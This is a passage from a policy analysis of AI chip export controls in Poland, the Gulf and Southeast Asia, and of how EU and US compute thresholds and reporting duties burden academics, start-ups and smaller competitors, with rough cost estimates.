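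His worry about the long term was reasonable, though. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Building one in Poland would have taken about twice as many chips as the country's basic cap allowed.

Poland's placement in the second category seems to have upset people there more than the limit on the number of chips. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist who had run a state-funded AI research centre, wrote that he couldn't understand how Poland had ended up in that category. He took the placement to mean that such countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence".

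The tiers also split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle. According to Notes from Poland, the European Commission expressed concern and said that selling chips to Europe would be good business for America and no threat to American security. A Polish company could still have rented chips in Germany, so the cap would have affected where Europe built its data centres more than who could use them.

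BIS announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, so nobody knows how a binding cap would have affected European opinion. But the Polish reaction shows that a limit can offend a government long before it reduces that government's access to chips.

Israel has since faced a different obstacle. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, a factory anywhere in the world needs a US licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the chips' designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers headquartered in Israel can't become authorized, so those without approved status face immediate disruption. Taiwanese designers can qualify, so the rule that formally abolished the three tiers also created a new ranking, which disadvantages a close American partner.

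### The Gulf bargain

The Gulf states waited longer for their chips than the eighteen allies did, but eventually got favourable terms. In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls beyond China to other countries where it saw a risk of diversion, as Hogan Lovells explained in *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* (2023). These included the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

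G42, the main AI company in Abu Dhabi, had close ties to Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. Within a few months G42 had also sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and Microsoft had agreed to invest $1.5 billion in it.

The larger agreements came when President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025. The United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, and the UAE promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large as its own. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, with several hundred thousand chips over five years. These plans still needed licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent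 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. That was probably more computing power than the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed either country by the end of 2027.

In July 2026 the department went further and let G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the UAE buy advanced chips without a licence. It also made military equipment and satellites easier to export, Freifeld reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The department cited the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its direct investment there, which the department valued at more than $1 trillion. These reasons had little to do with how safely the UAE handled chips.

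EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) describes the state of Gulf investment in October. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, had backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February. Core42 was expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts. In Abu Dhabi, construction continued on Stargate UAE, a data centre whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Licences and construction plans don't show how many chips have arrived, and a late delivery may have causes other than export rules. Strikes in March damaged two of Amazon's data-centre sites in the UAE.

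The Gulf's response to the chip limits looks more like a bargain than a grievance. Washington got G42 to give up Huawei and attracted Gulf money to American companies, while Abu Dhabi got the best chips available. Much of the investment isn't a cost to the Gulf, since the investors own shares and data centres that may well earn a good return. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute goes further and argues that the Gulf will gain autonomy over time by building into the American system.

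The bargain is less secure than it looks, however, because licence-free access for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two companies haven't become American by then, they must ask BIS for an opinion on their status, and the July rule doesn't define what becoming American involves. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to keep the status without restructuring the companies. In November, the remote-access rule added a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved companies. G42's position may be largely unchanged, but a company planning a data centre for the next decade has to cope with rules that have changed several times in three years.

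Few other countries could make a similar deal. Poland, for example, can't offer a trillion dollars of investment or a base for operations against Iran. The Gulf case therefore shows that conditions on chip access needn't cause resentment when the partner has something Washington wants and gets a lot in return. It is weaker evidence about partners with less to offer.

### Five countries in November 2026

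On 16 November 2026 BIS extended its chip licensing to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The announcement followed new allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies doing so.

The next day, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance*. American officials had already inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, after Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation. Wong said Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use the country to get round them. His ministers began talks with the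 head of BIS about "trusted access" for Singaporean users.

Most of the trade that appears to depend on Singapore never goes there. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore in the 2025 figures, but only 1 per cent of its chips were in use in the country. Wong expected Singapore to lose some transshipment business and thought it could manage the loss. He was more concerned about local companies and data centres that needed the chips.

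Malaysia has more to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment. Yet the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply and accepted that chips were strategic assets, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. But he said Malaysia had received no evidence for the accusation that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips, and that he wanted to know who those tenants were and see the shipping documents.

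A week later the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, and Johari's ministry had data centres told not to host or serve them. Malaysia had already tightened its own rules in July, with new requirements for the export and transit of American AI chips. Four days before the American announcement, Johari had also said that data centres would have to disclose how many of these chips they imported. He later limited this to chips covered by American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). His ministry still doesn't have details of the operators' Chinese customers. One analyst explained that operators had never had to disclose these details and that most were bound by confidentiality agreements.

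Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, respected the American decision but reminded Washington that Indonesia was "also a friend of the US" and had always been nonaligned, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). The newspaper feared in an editorial, *Chip diplomacy* (2026), that Indonesia would become "collateral damage" in a contest it could do little to influence.

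Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that Brazilian officials considered contesting the rule but weren't very worried about it. They recognised that the United States has broad control over the supply of these chips. Queiroz points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (2026) that the rule could still affect a supercomputer Brazil's federal government wants to buy.

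None of the governments in these accounts refused to cooperate. BIS had threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in its export system. It also gave countries an incentive to help. When it decides on a licence for Brazil, it will consider the country's export controls and how far its authorities cooperate with the United States, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026).

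China reacted most angrily, although the new licences were for other countries. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and promised "necessary measures" in response, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. China could respond by tightening limits on its exports of critical minerals, an economist at Capital Economics told The Straits Times for *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. She thought that would all but end its trade truce with the US. Tighter mineral limits could also cost far more than any delay to a Malaysian data centre.

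### What has it cost so far?

The share prices are the most reliable figures. On 17 November, two Malaysian companies that build data centres, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each fell by nearly 20 per cent. YTL Power, which works with Nvidia, fell by almost 10 per cent. These falls reflect investors' forecasts, made on a single day, of lost profits, and they aren't adjusted for movements in the wider market. The companies are also unusually exposed to a slowdown in construction, and a builder in another country may gain some of the work that MN Holdings loses.

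There is less evidence of actual delays. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA for *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that he expected "delays of months" for new projects with Chinese links, and that lenders won't commit until they know when the chips will arrive. *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries* offers a useful but third-hand precedent. In it, NextShark cites an analyst who said an earlier American chip rule had delayed the award of projects by six to seven months.

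The announcement of the rule can't have caused all of the delay. Hendrichs mentioned Malaysian deals that had gone on hold before BIS announced it, perhaps because investors saw it coming. On 20 November Trump also threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. If investment in Malaysia falls in 2027, that threat may be part of the reason.

A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project gave the most pessimistic forecast, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". But he also said operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, expecting to profit even if they had to pay a penalty for not using it. Some of that capacity might therefore never have been built, even without limits on chip access. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, where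 most of the boom is, said capital had "become more selective" but hadn't left.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose half of the $30 billion that Malaysia approved in nine months starts six months late, and that a year's delay costs investors 7 per cent of the money. The loss is

$$\$30\text{ billion} \times 0.5 \times 0.07 \times 0.5 \approx \$0.5\text{ billion}$$

This would be a one-off cost. The estimate is probably too high, because investors can use most of the money for something else while they wait.

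If investors cancel that half altogether, Malaysia loses $15 billion of construction, but the global loss is smaller because the investors can build elsewhere. If the Malaysian projects would have earned two percentage points a year more than the best alternative, the global loss is $300 million a year. Malaysia's own loss could be larger, since it also loses wages and taxes. Attributing a tenth of the cost to AI safety gives a one-time cost of about $50 million for the delay, or about $30 million a year for the cancellations.

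Those figures leave out the other four countries. Indonesia attracted about $10.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026 in an investment category that is largely data centres, so its exposure is probably about a third of Malaysia's. The estimate also partly overlaps with Nvidia's lost sales, because Nvidia loses chip sales when a data centre is cancelled.

### Chinese chips and independent computing power

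Of the partner states, Malaysia came closest to buying Chinese chips, which we would expect partners to do if resentment were driving them away from the United States. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The order would have been small compared with those for a large data centre.

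The small number of purchases doesn't mean that nobody was interested, because some buyers may have stayed with American chips for fear of American penalties. Days before the Malaysian announcement, BIS had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. Okun and Viterale report in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that China's commerce ministry replied that companies that carried out those restrictions might break Chinese law. A Malaysian company with customers in both countries could therefore get into trouble whatever it did.

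Many governments are also paying for their own computing power, but it is hard to attribute much of this spending to chip limits. Although the European gigafactory plan came a month after the AI Diffusion Rule, Poland had announced its AI spending two months before the rule, and the minister's promise about AI leadership also came before it. Europe had other reasons to want independence too, including its reliance on American cloud companies.

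These programmes also mostly depend on American chips. A gigafactory would make Europe less dependent on Amazon's data centres but no less dependent on Nvidia. The same is true in the Gulf, where almost all the hardware comes from Nvidia. Chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals, so switching to them wouldn't free a buyer from the rules. This spending doesn't reduce American leverage much, at least until someone else makes good enough chips.

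The November rule may even make this kind of independence harder. Hendrichs lists research institutes, telephone companies and state AI projects among those in Singapore that will need licences because they want to own their chips, while companies that rent from an American cloud provider will notice the rule less. In his view, countries can go on using AI, but "the ambition to be the place where the computing sits" suffers. That is a loss to a government that wanted control over its own systems, even if its citizens can still use the same AI services.

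### Lasting harm or adaptation?

People who expect lasting harm have a good argument that the rules do more damage as they accumulate. One rule is a nuisance, but each new one makes it harder to keep both American and Chinese customers. South-East Asian governments have asked for more than a decade not to have to choose between the two countries. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told Okun and Viterale that the burden on Singapore and Malaysia would grow "until you are forced to make a decision".

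China can also penalize companies that comply with American chip limits. It punished South Korean companies after their government accepted an American missile-defence system, and Australian companies after their government questioned the origins of COVID-19. If it does the same to Malaysian companies that drop Chinese customers, they will lose money because of an American policy and may blame the United States.

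The opposite argument is that partners complain and then adapt, because nobody else sells what they need. The officials in Brasília came close to saying this. Malaysia's trade minister thought the rules would at least give investors clear direction. Some of the adaptation may also benefit the countries. Singapore and Malaysia have laws to control strategic exports, but Thailand hasn't fully implemented its system and Indonesia has no dedicated one. Maria Monica Wihardja, an economist at a Singapore research institute, told CNA that the restrictions were "a good wake-up call" that could make the region more attractive to investors in the longer run.

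The cases so far fit the second argument better. G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers, Singapore offered inspections and Malaysia told its data centres to comply. Poland complained about a cap that it was far from reaching, and the cap was withdrawn before it limited the country's access to chips.

But all of this happened while Nvidia had no close rival, so it is poor evidence of what partners will do when they have a choice. A government that complies because it has to may resent the limits as much as one that refuses. The European case is inconclusive because the rule didn't last long enough, and many other things, including tariffs, have since strained relations between Europe and Washington. The South-East Asian case is only weeks old, and many refused licences could quickly change the mood there.

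The lasting harm therefore depends heavily on whether Huawei or another supplier can offer a good substitute within the next few years. If one can, partners who had to wait for licences will have a reason to switch, perhaps permanently. Otherwise, most of the harm will be delay and paperwork. Uncertainty makes switching more likely, because a company in Abu Dhabi that doesn't know whether it can buy American chips after April 2027 has reason to look for another supplier even if BIS eventually approves the sale.

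## Do compute thresholds and reporting duties slow academic and start-up research?

Very few universities and start-ups train models large enough to reach compute thresholds, whereas export limits affect anyone who wants the chips. A typical academic group would need about a thousand times its usual computing power to reach the thresholds that trigger safety duties. But the thresholds are fixed while computing gets cheaper, so more small developers will gradually reach them.

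### What each threshold triggers

The European Union's AI Act uses two compute thresholds, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines. A model above it that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose AI. Its provider, meaning whoever puts it on the EU market under their own name, must document how the model works, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

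The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model should be exempt because it is less capable than the best ones. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is just as capable. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

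American thresholds are higher. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for most models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same figure. According to the law firm ZwillGen, every developer above it must publish a transparency report with each new model, including contact details, supported languages and intended uses. Most of the other duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

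New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same compute and revenue tests. Its original version counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A start-up that spent $200 million of its investors' money on training would have counted as large under that version, but now it won't until its revenue passes the threshold.

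The EU has no revenue test for the duties it places on models above its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so even a start-up with no revenue would have to test and secure such a model. The Act gives small firms some relief elsewhere, and the EU extended this to somewhat larger firms in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

### Who can afford to reach them?

A rule of thumb gives the amount of computation needed to train a language model:

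$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and $D$ is the number of tokens (the short pieces of text the model learns from). For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. A modern chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rent for $2.50 an hour. At those rates, training would take about 29,000 chip-hours and cost about $73,000. The table applies the same rates to the thresholds.

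| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of rented chips | Time on eight chips | Duties it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 × 10²² | $73,000 | 5 months | None |
| 10²³ | $174,000 | 1 year | EU documentation and copyright |
| 10²⁵ | $17 million | 99 years | EU testing and security |
| 10²⁶ | $174 million | 990 years | California and New York laws |

These costs cover one successful training run and leave out salaries, data and failed experiments.

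Most academics have fewer than eight modern chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers in April 2024. Respondents could typically use one to eight chips for a few days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Only a tenth had access to Nvidia's H100, then its newest data-centre chip. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower, and some waited days to use them.

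Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long various models would take to train on such equipment. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, would take 32 days on eight H100s. At the speed assumed above, that is about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of the lowest threshold. The survey was small, its respondents chose to take part, and chips have improved since. But 10²⁵ FLOP is more than a thousand times what that training run would use, so better chips alone won't bring an ordinary research group near it.

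A few institutions have far more. One of the survey's respondents expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 H100s, which could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month if all were used to train one model. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), an earlier survey of language researchers from universities and industry, found that 15 participants had access to about 86 per cent of the chips reported.

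Laws differ on whether they exempt these unusual universities. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, but California has no such exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Some Californian universities take in well over $500 million a year, so one that trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP might count as a large developer. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but this may not cover a model that a university releases for anyone to use.

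Start-ups are more likely to reach the EU's lower threshold. The same 7-billion-parameter model would cross it if trained on 2.4 trillion tokens of text, which would cost $174,000. The Commission's preliminary proposal set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. That would have covered many more small projects, because a training run of that size costs only $17,000. Raising the threshold tenfold took the $73,000 model out of scope.

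The EU also has lighter rules for developers who release a model free of charge under a truly open licence. They needn't keep technical documentation for regulators, write documentation for companies that build on the model or appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. None of these exemptions applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports an Austrian regulator's estimate that Meta's open model Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. That much compute would cost $66 million at the rates in the table, so only very expensive projects lose the exemptions.

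### How many hours would reporting take?

The clearest official estimate comes from BIS's 2024 proposal to make developers report on their largest models, the rule that Winter and Bullock compared to an email every few months. BIS expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, of whom there were between zero and 15 (Federal Register (2024)). With 15 companies, that would be 333 hours each. At the $118 an hour that the Commerce Department used for a manager's time in its cloud proposal, each company would pay $39,000 a year and the whole industry $590,000. For a company that had just spent $174 million on a training run, $39,000 would be about 0.02% of that amount.

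Reporting would have taken more than a single email, though. Each quarter, a company would have had to tell BIS what it planned for the next six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. After its last relevant project, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, said quarterly reporting was too burdensome. It wanted to report once or twice a year and have 60 days to answer follow-up questions. By BIS's figures, reporting half as often would save the industry at most about $300,000 a year. The deadlines might matter more than the hours spent reporting, because the engineers who know the answers are often busy finishing the model.

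BIS concluded that small companies would be unaffected, since none could afford to reach the thresholds. That was right for language models but less certain for biological ones. The 2023 order set a threshold of only 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genes and proteins. A well-funded laboratory could spend the $174,000 needed to reach it, and BIS's definition of a company could include a university. BIS planned to cover these models in a separate survey, but didn't estimate what that survey would cost. Trump later revoked the order, which removed the basis for both surveys.

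The Commission's FAQ describes the EU duties at length but does not estimate their cost. Some invented numbers give a sense of scale. If documentation and copyright work take 400 hours at $118 an hour, they cost $47,000. That would add 27 per cent to the cost of the smallest training run covered, but well under 1 per cent to the cost of a $17 million run. An open-source developer with only 100 hours of work would pay $12,000, or 7 per cent of the cost of the smallest run.

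Testing and security cost much more. Ten extra staff would cost $2.4 million a year at $240,000 each, the average cost of a BIS employee in the chip-tracking estimate. That is substantial for a start-up that has just spent $17 million on its first model above 10²⁵ FLOP. But a careful developer would test its model and protect it from theft anyway, so only part of the $2.4 million is additional.

### More models cross a fixed line each year

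Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds by 2028. They assumed that the total computing used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would use 30 to 40 per cent of it to train models for release. They divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year.

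| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 |

The forecasts are highly uncertain, with 90 per cent ranges for 2028 of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's 90 per cent ranges, but the method relies on a database that omits less notable models, so the medians are probably too low. But some of the models will never be sold in Europe, and one company may release many.

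As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross the compute threshold. Kumar and Manning used an estimate that chips become about 1.65 times as efficient each year. If rental prices fell to match, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run that costs $17 million now would cost about $3.9 million in three years. The resulting model would probably be far behind the best models by then, but its developer would still have to do the testing and reporting that legislators designed for the leading developers.

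Regulators could avoid this by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. But a model doesn't become safer because someone else has trained a bigger one. If a certain amount of compute is enough to make a model useful for designing a weapon, a moving threshold would eventually exempt dangerous models. In the benign world that danger doesn't exist, so a fixed threshold only adds cost.

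The Commission must adjust its threshold when technology makes this necessary, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. The July amendments to the AI Act postponed many duties for high-risk uses of AI but none for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The National Law Review notes that California must review its definitions every year.

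If 30 companies have models above 10²⁵ FLOP and each needs the ten extra staff, they would cost $72 million a year in total, or $36 million if the companies would have done half the work anyway. All of that counts toward the safety premium, but the cost of the copyright policy doesn't, since that policy protects authors and publishers. If the number of companies doubled by 2028, the premium would double too.

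### What happens to people who modify a model?

Most academics and start-ups adapt existing models instead of training their own. A duty on everyone who adapts a model would affect far more people than you would expect from the thresholds.

The EU has largely avoided slowing researchers and start-ups that modify existing models. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, and then only has to document the changes and the new training data. For Llama 3 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $22 million in chip rental. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a little extra training, uses a tiny fraction of that compute.

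Someone who modifies a model may not know how much computing went into the original. If the original poses systemic risk, the Commission's guidelines use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That much computing still costs almost $6 million.

New York's law is less clear about fine-tuning. It counts both the original training run and later modifications towards 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), it doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. Fine-tuning isn't on that list. A start-up that slightly retrains someone else's 10²⁶ FLOP model might therefore pay a lawyer to find out whether it has become a frontier developer, although with revenue below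 $500 million it would escape the heaviest duties.

### How should a developer count its computing?

The formula covers one training run, but developers also use compute to generate artificial training data, run experiments and train models that they abandon because they turn out badly. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) show that a model's total can depend heavily on what a regulator counts. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but according to Casper and colleagues, that figure left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned.

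Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including discarded attempts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would exclude discarded attempts. If a start-up's final run took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after failed runs totalling 5 × 10²⁴, it would be above the EU threshold if the failed runs counted and well below it if they didn't. Counting them makes the rule harder to cheat, but it brings in more developers and penalises inexperienced ones, who probably need more attempts.

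Some of their other proposals would help small developers. They would leave out the compute used to make any open model or dataset that a developer gets free from someone else, so a university that improved an open model would count only its own work. They would also exclude compute used purely to reduce risks to society, so that nobody crosses a threshold by testing for safety. They would accept reasonable estimates, but in return developers would have to produce an itemised report that an auditor could check.

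Counting training compute is unlikely to be a large expense for most developers. Any developer near 10²⁵ FLOP has paid millions of dollars for chips and can estimate its compute from the bills. A rough estimate is enough unless the total is close to the threshold, where different counting methods give different answers. The few developers in that position may train a slightly smaller model instead, which would be a loss to research that compliance costs don't include.

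### Legal uncertainty and cautious suppliers

A developer can also be unsure whether the rules apply. The EU's 10²³ threshold only indicates whether a model is general-purpose, so a smaller model may still count if it can do many different things, and a larger one doesn't count if it only transcribes speech. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission keeps broad discretion to decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones.

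Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. The Commission considers that using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a service the company provides to others. A start-up that trained its own model to process customers' documents might need legal advice on whether the Act applies, even if no customer ever used the model directly.

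Suppliers might also turn small customers away to avoid trouble. The threshold laws give cloud companies little reason to do this, because the duties fall on the developer. Requirements to check customers give them more reason, because refusing an obscure foreign laboratory can be cheaper than investigating it. The more likely problem with thresholds is that a large company withholds an open model from a country to avoid the duties there, and academics in that country lose a tool they could never have afforded to build.

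### Complaints and evidence

SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, had a main threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, far beyond the reach of any university. But in August 2024, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that the bill would harm academic research by discouraging companies from releasing open models. She was especially worried that it would make developers liable for what others did with their models and require them to be able to shut models down.

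SB 53 dropped that approach, and an analysis for the California State Assembly calls the bill "very light-touch". The bill also includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, which will go ahead only if the legislature funds it (PolicyRisk). If it does, Californian academics could gain more computing from SB 53 than they would lose to its reporting duties.

The French start-up Mistral, which publishes many of its models, joined dozens of large companies in July 2025 in asking the EU to delay the AI Act's main duties by two years. The same month, it agreed to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Mistral evidently thought the duties were burdensome but manageable, though that doesn't tell us much about whether a company with ten employees could manage them.

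Li's warning, Mistral's request and CCIA's objection were predictions by parties with a stake in the outcome. None of them is evidence that anyone dropped a project or moved it abroad. SB 1047 never took effect, and BIS never finalised its reporting rule. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models for only four months, so any damage from the European rules may not have shown up yet.

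A better test would examine how much computing developers use. If the duties deter them, an unusual number of models should be trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP, as companies' reported incomes sometimes cluster just below a tax threshold. Researchers could also compare how soon open models reach Europe and other places, but they would need to separate the effect of the thresholds from that of European data-protection law, which can also make a company hold back a model.

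## Do the rules favour large incumbents, and do they outlast their purpose?

Complying with a rule often costs a small firm almost as much as a large one. If customer checks cost each firm $1 million a year, they take 10 per cent of revenue at a firm with revenue of $10 million and 0.01 per cent at a firm with $10 billion. If both firms previously kept 15 per cent of revenue as profit, the small firm loses two-thirds of its profit and the large firm loses less than 0.1 per cent. The small firm may close or never start, and its customers would then go to larger rivals.

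Not all compliance costs are fixed. In the Commerce Department's high estimate for its 2024 cloud proposal, about $54,500 of each firm's $93,000 annual cost didn't depend on how many customers it checked. That fixed cost is 2.7 per cent of revenue for a reseller with $2 million in revenue, which would hurt but rarely put a firm out of business. It would matter much more if the trade group's figure of over $1 million to set up a programme were typical.

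### Privileged status

A government can also favour some companies directly by giving them a general permission while others must apply case by case. The AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, would have done this. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a company from the United States or a close ally could have applied for a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. It would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. Companies from elsewhere could have applied only for authorisations tied to a named place and a maximum size.

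Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argues that, under the rule, a "cartel of privileged companies" would have supplied about 150 countries and benefited as limits on supply raised prices. Its members would have grown close to the officials who supervised them and pressed for interpretations of the rule that protected their position, while new companies struggled to get in, however good their products.

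This was a forecast about a rule that BIS never enforced, and parts of it look too pessimistic. Small orders needed no licence, so most start-ups could have ignored the scheme. The firms in difficulty would have been medium-sized ones that wanted, say, 5,000 chips in Brazil. The largest cloud companies, the supposed winners, also strongly opposed the rule, according to an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash*. We would not expect that if the rule had made them a cartel. But the government intended to favour American suppliers. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

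The remote-access rule of November 2026 favours companies by nationality. A company with its headquarters in the United States can bring advanced chips into Malaysia without the new licence that its Malaysian competitors need. A small American company qualifies as easily as a large one, though few start-ups build data centres in Johor. The advantage is also limited because, as WilmerHale point out, the separate licence for renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies has no exception for American operators. In Malaysia, American companies mainly gain the time their competitors spend waiting for licences. In a global estimate, most of that gain is a transfer from Malaysian firms to American ones.

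### The evidence from data protection

Nobody has measured how compute rules affect competition. The closest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, enforceable since 25 May 2018. It covers firms anywhere that target EU residents and process their personal data, and fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, audience measurement and similar services. They visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. A week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites used 15 per cent fewer vendors. They were more likely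 to keep large vendors than small ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

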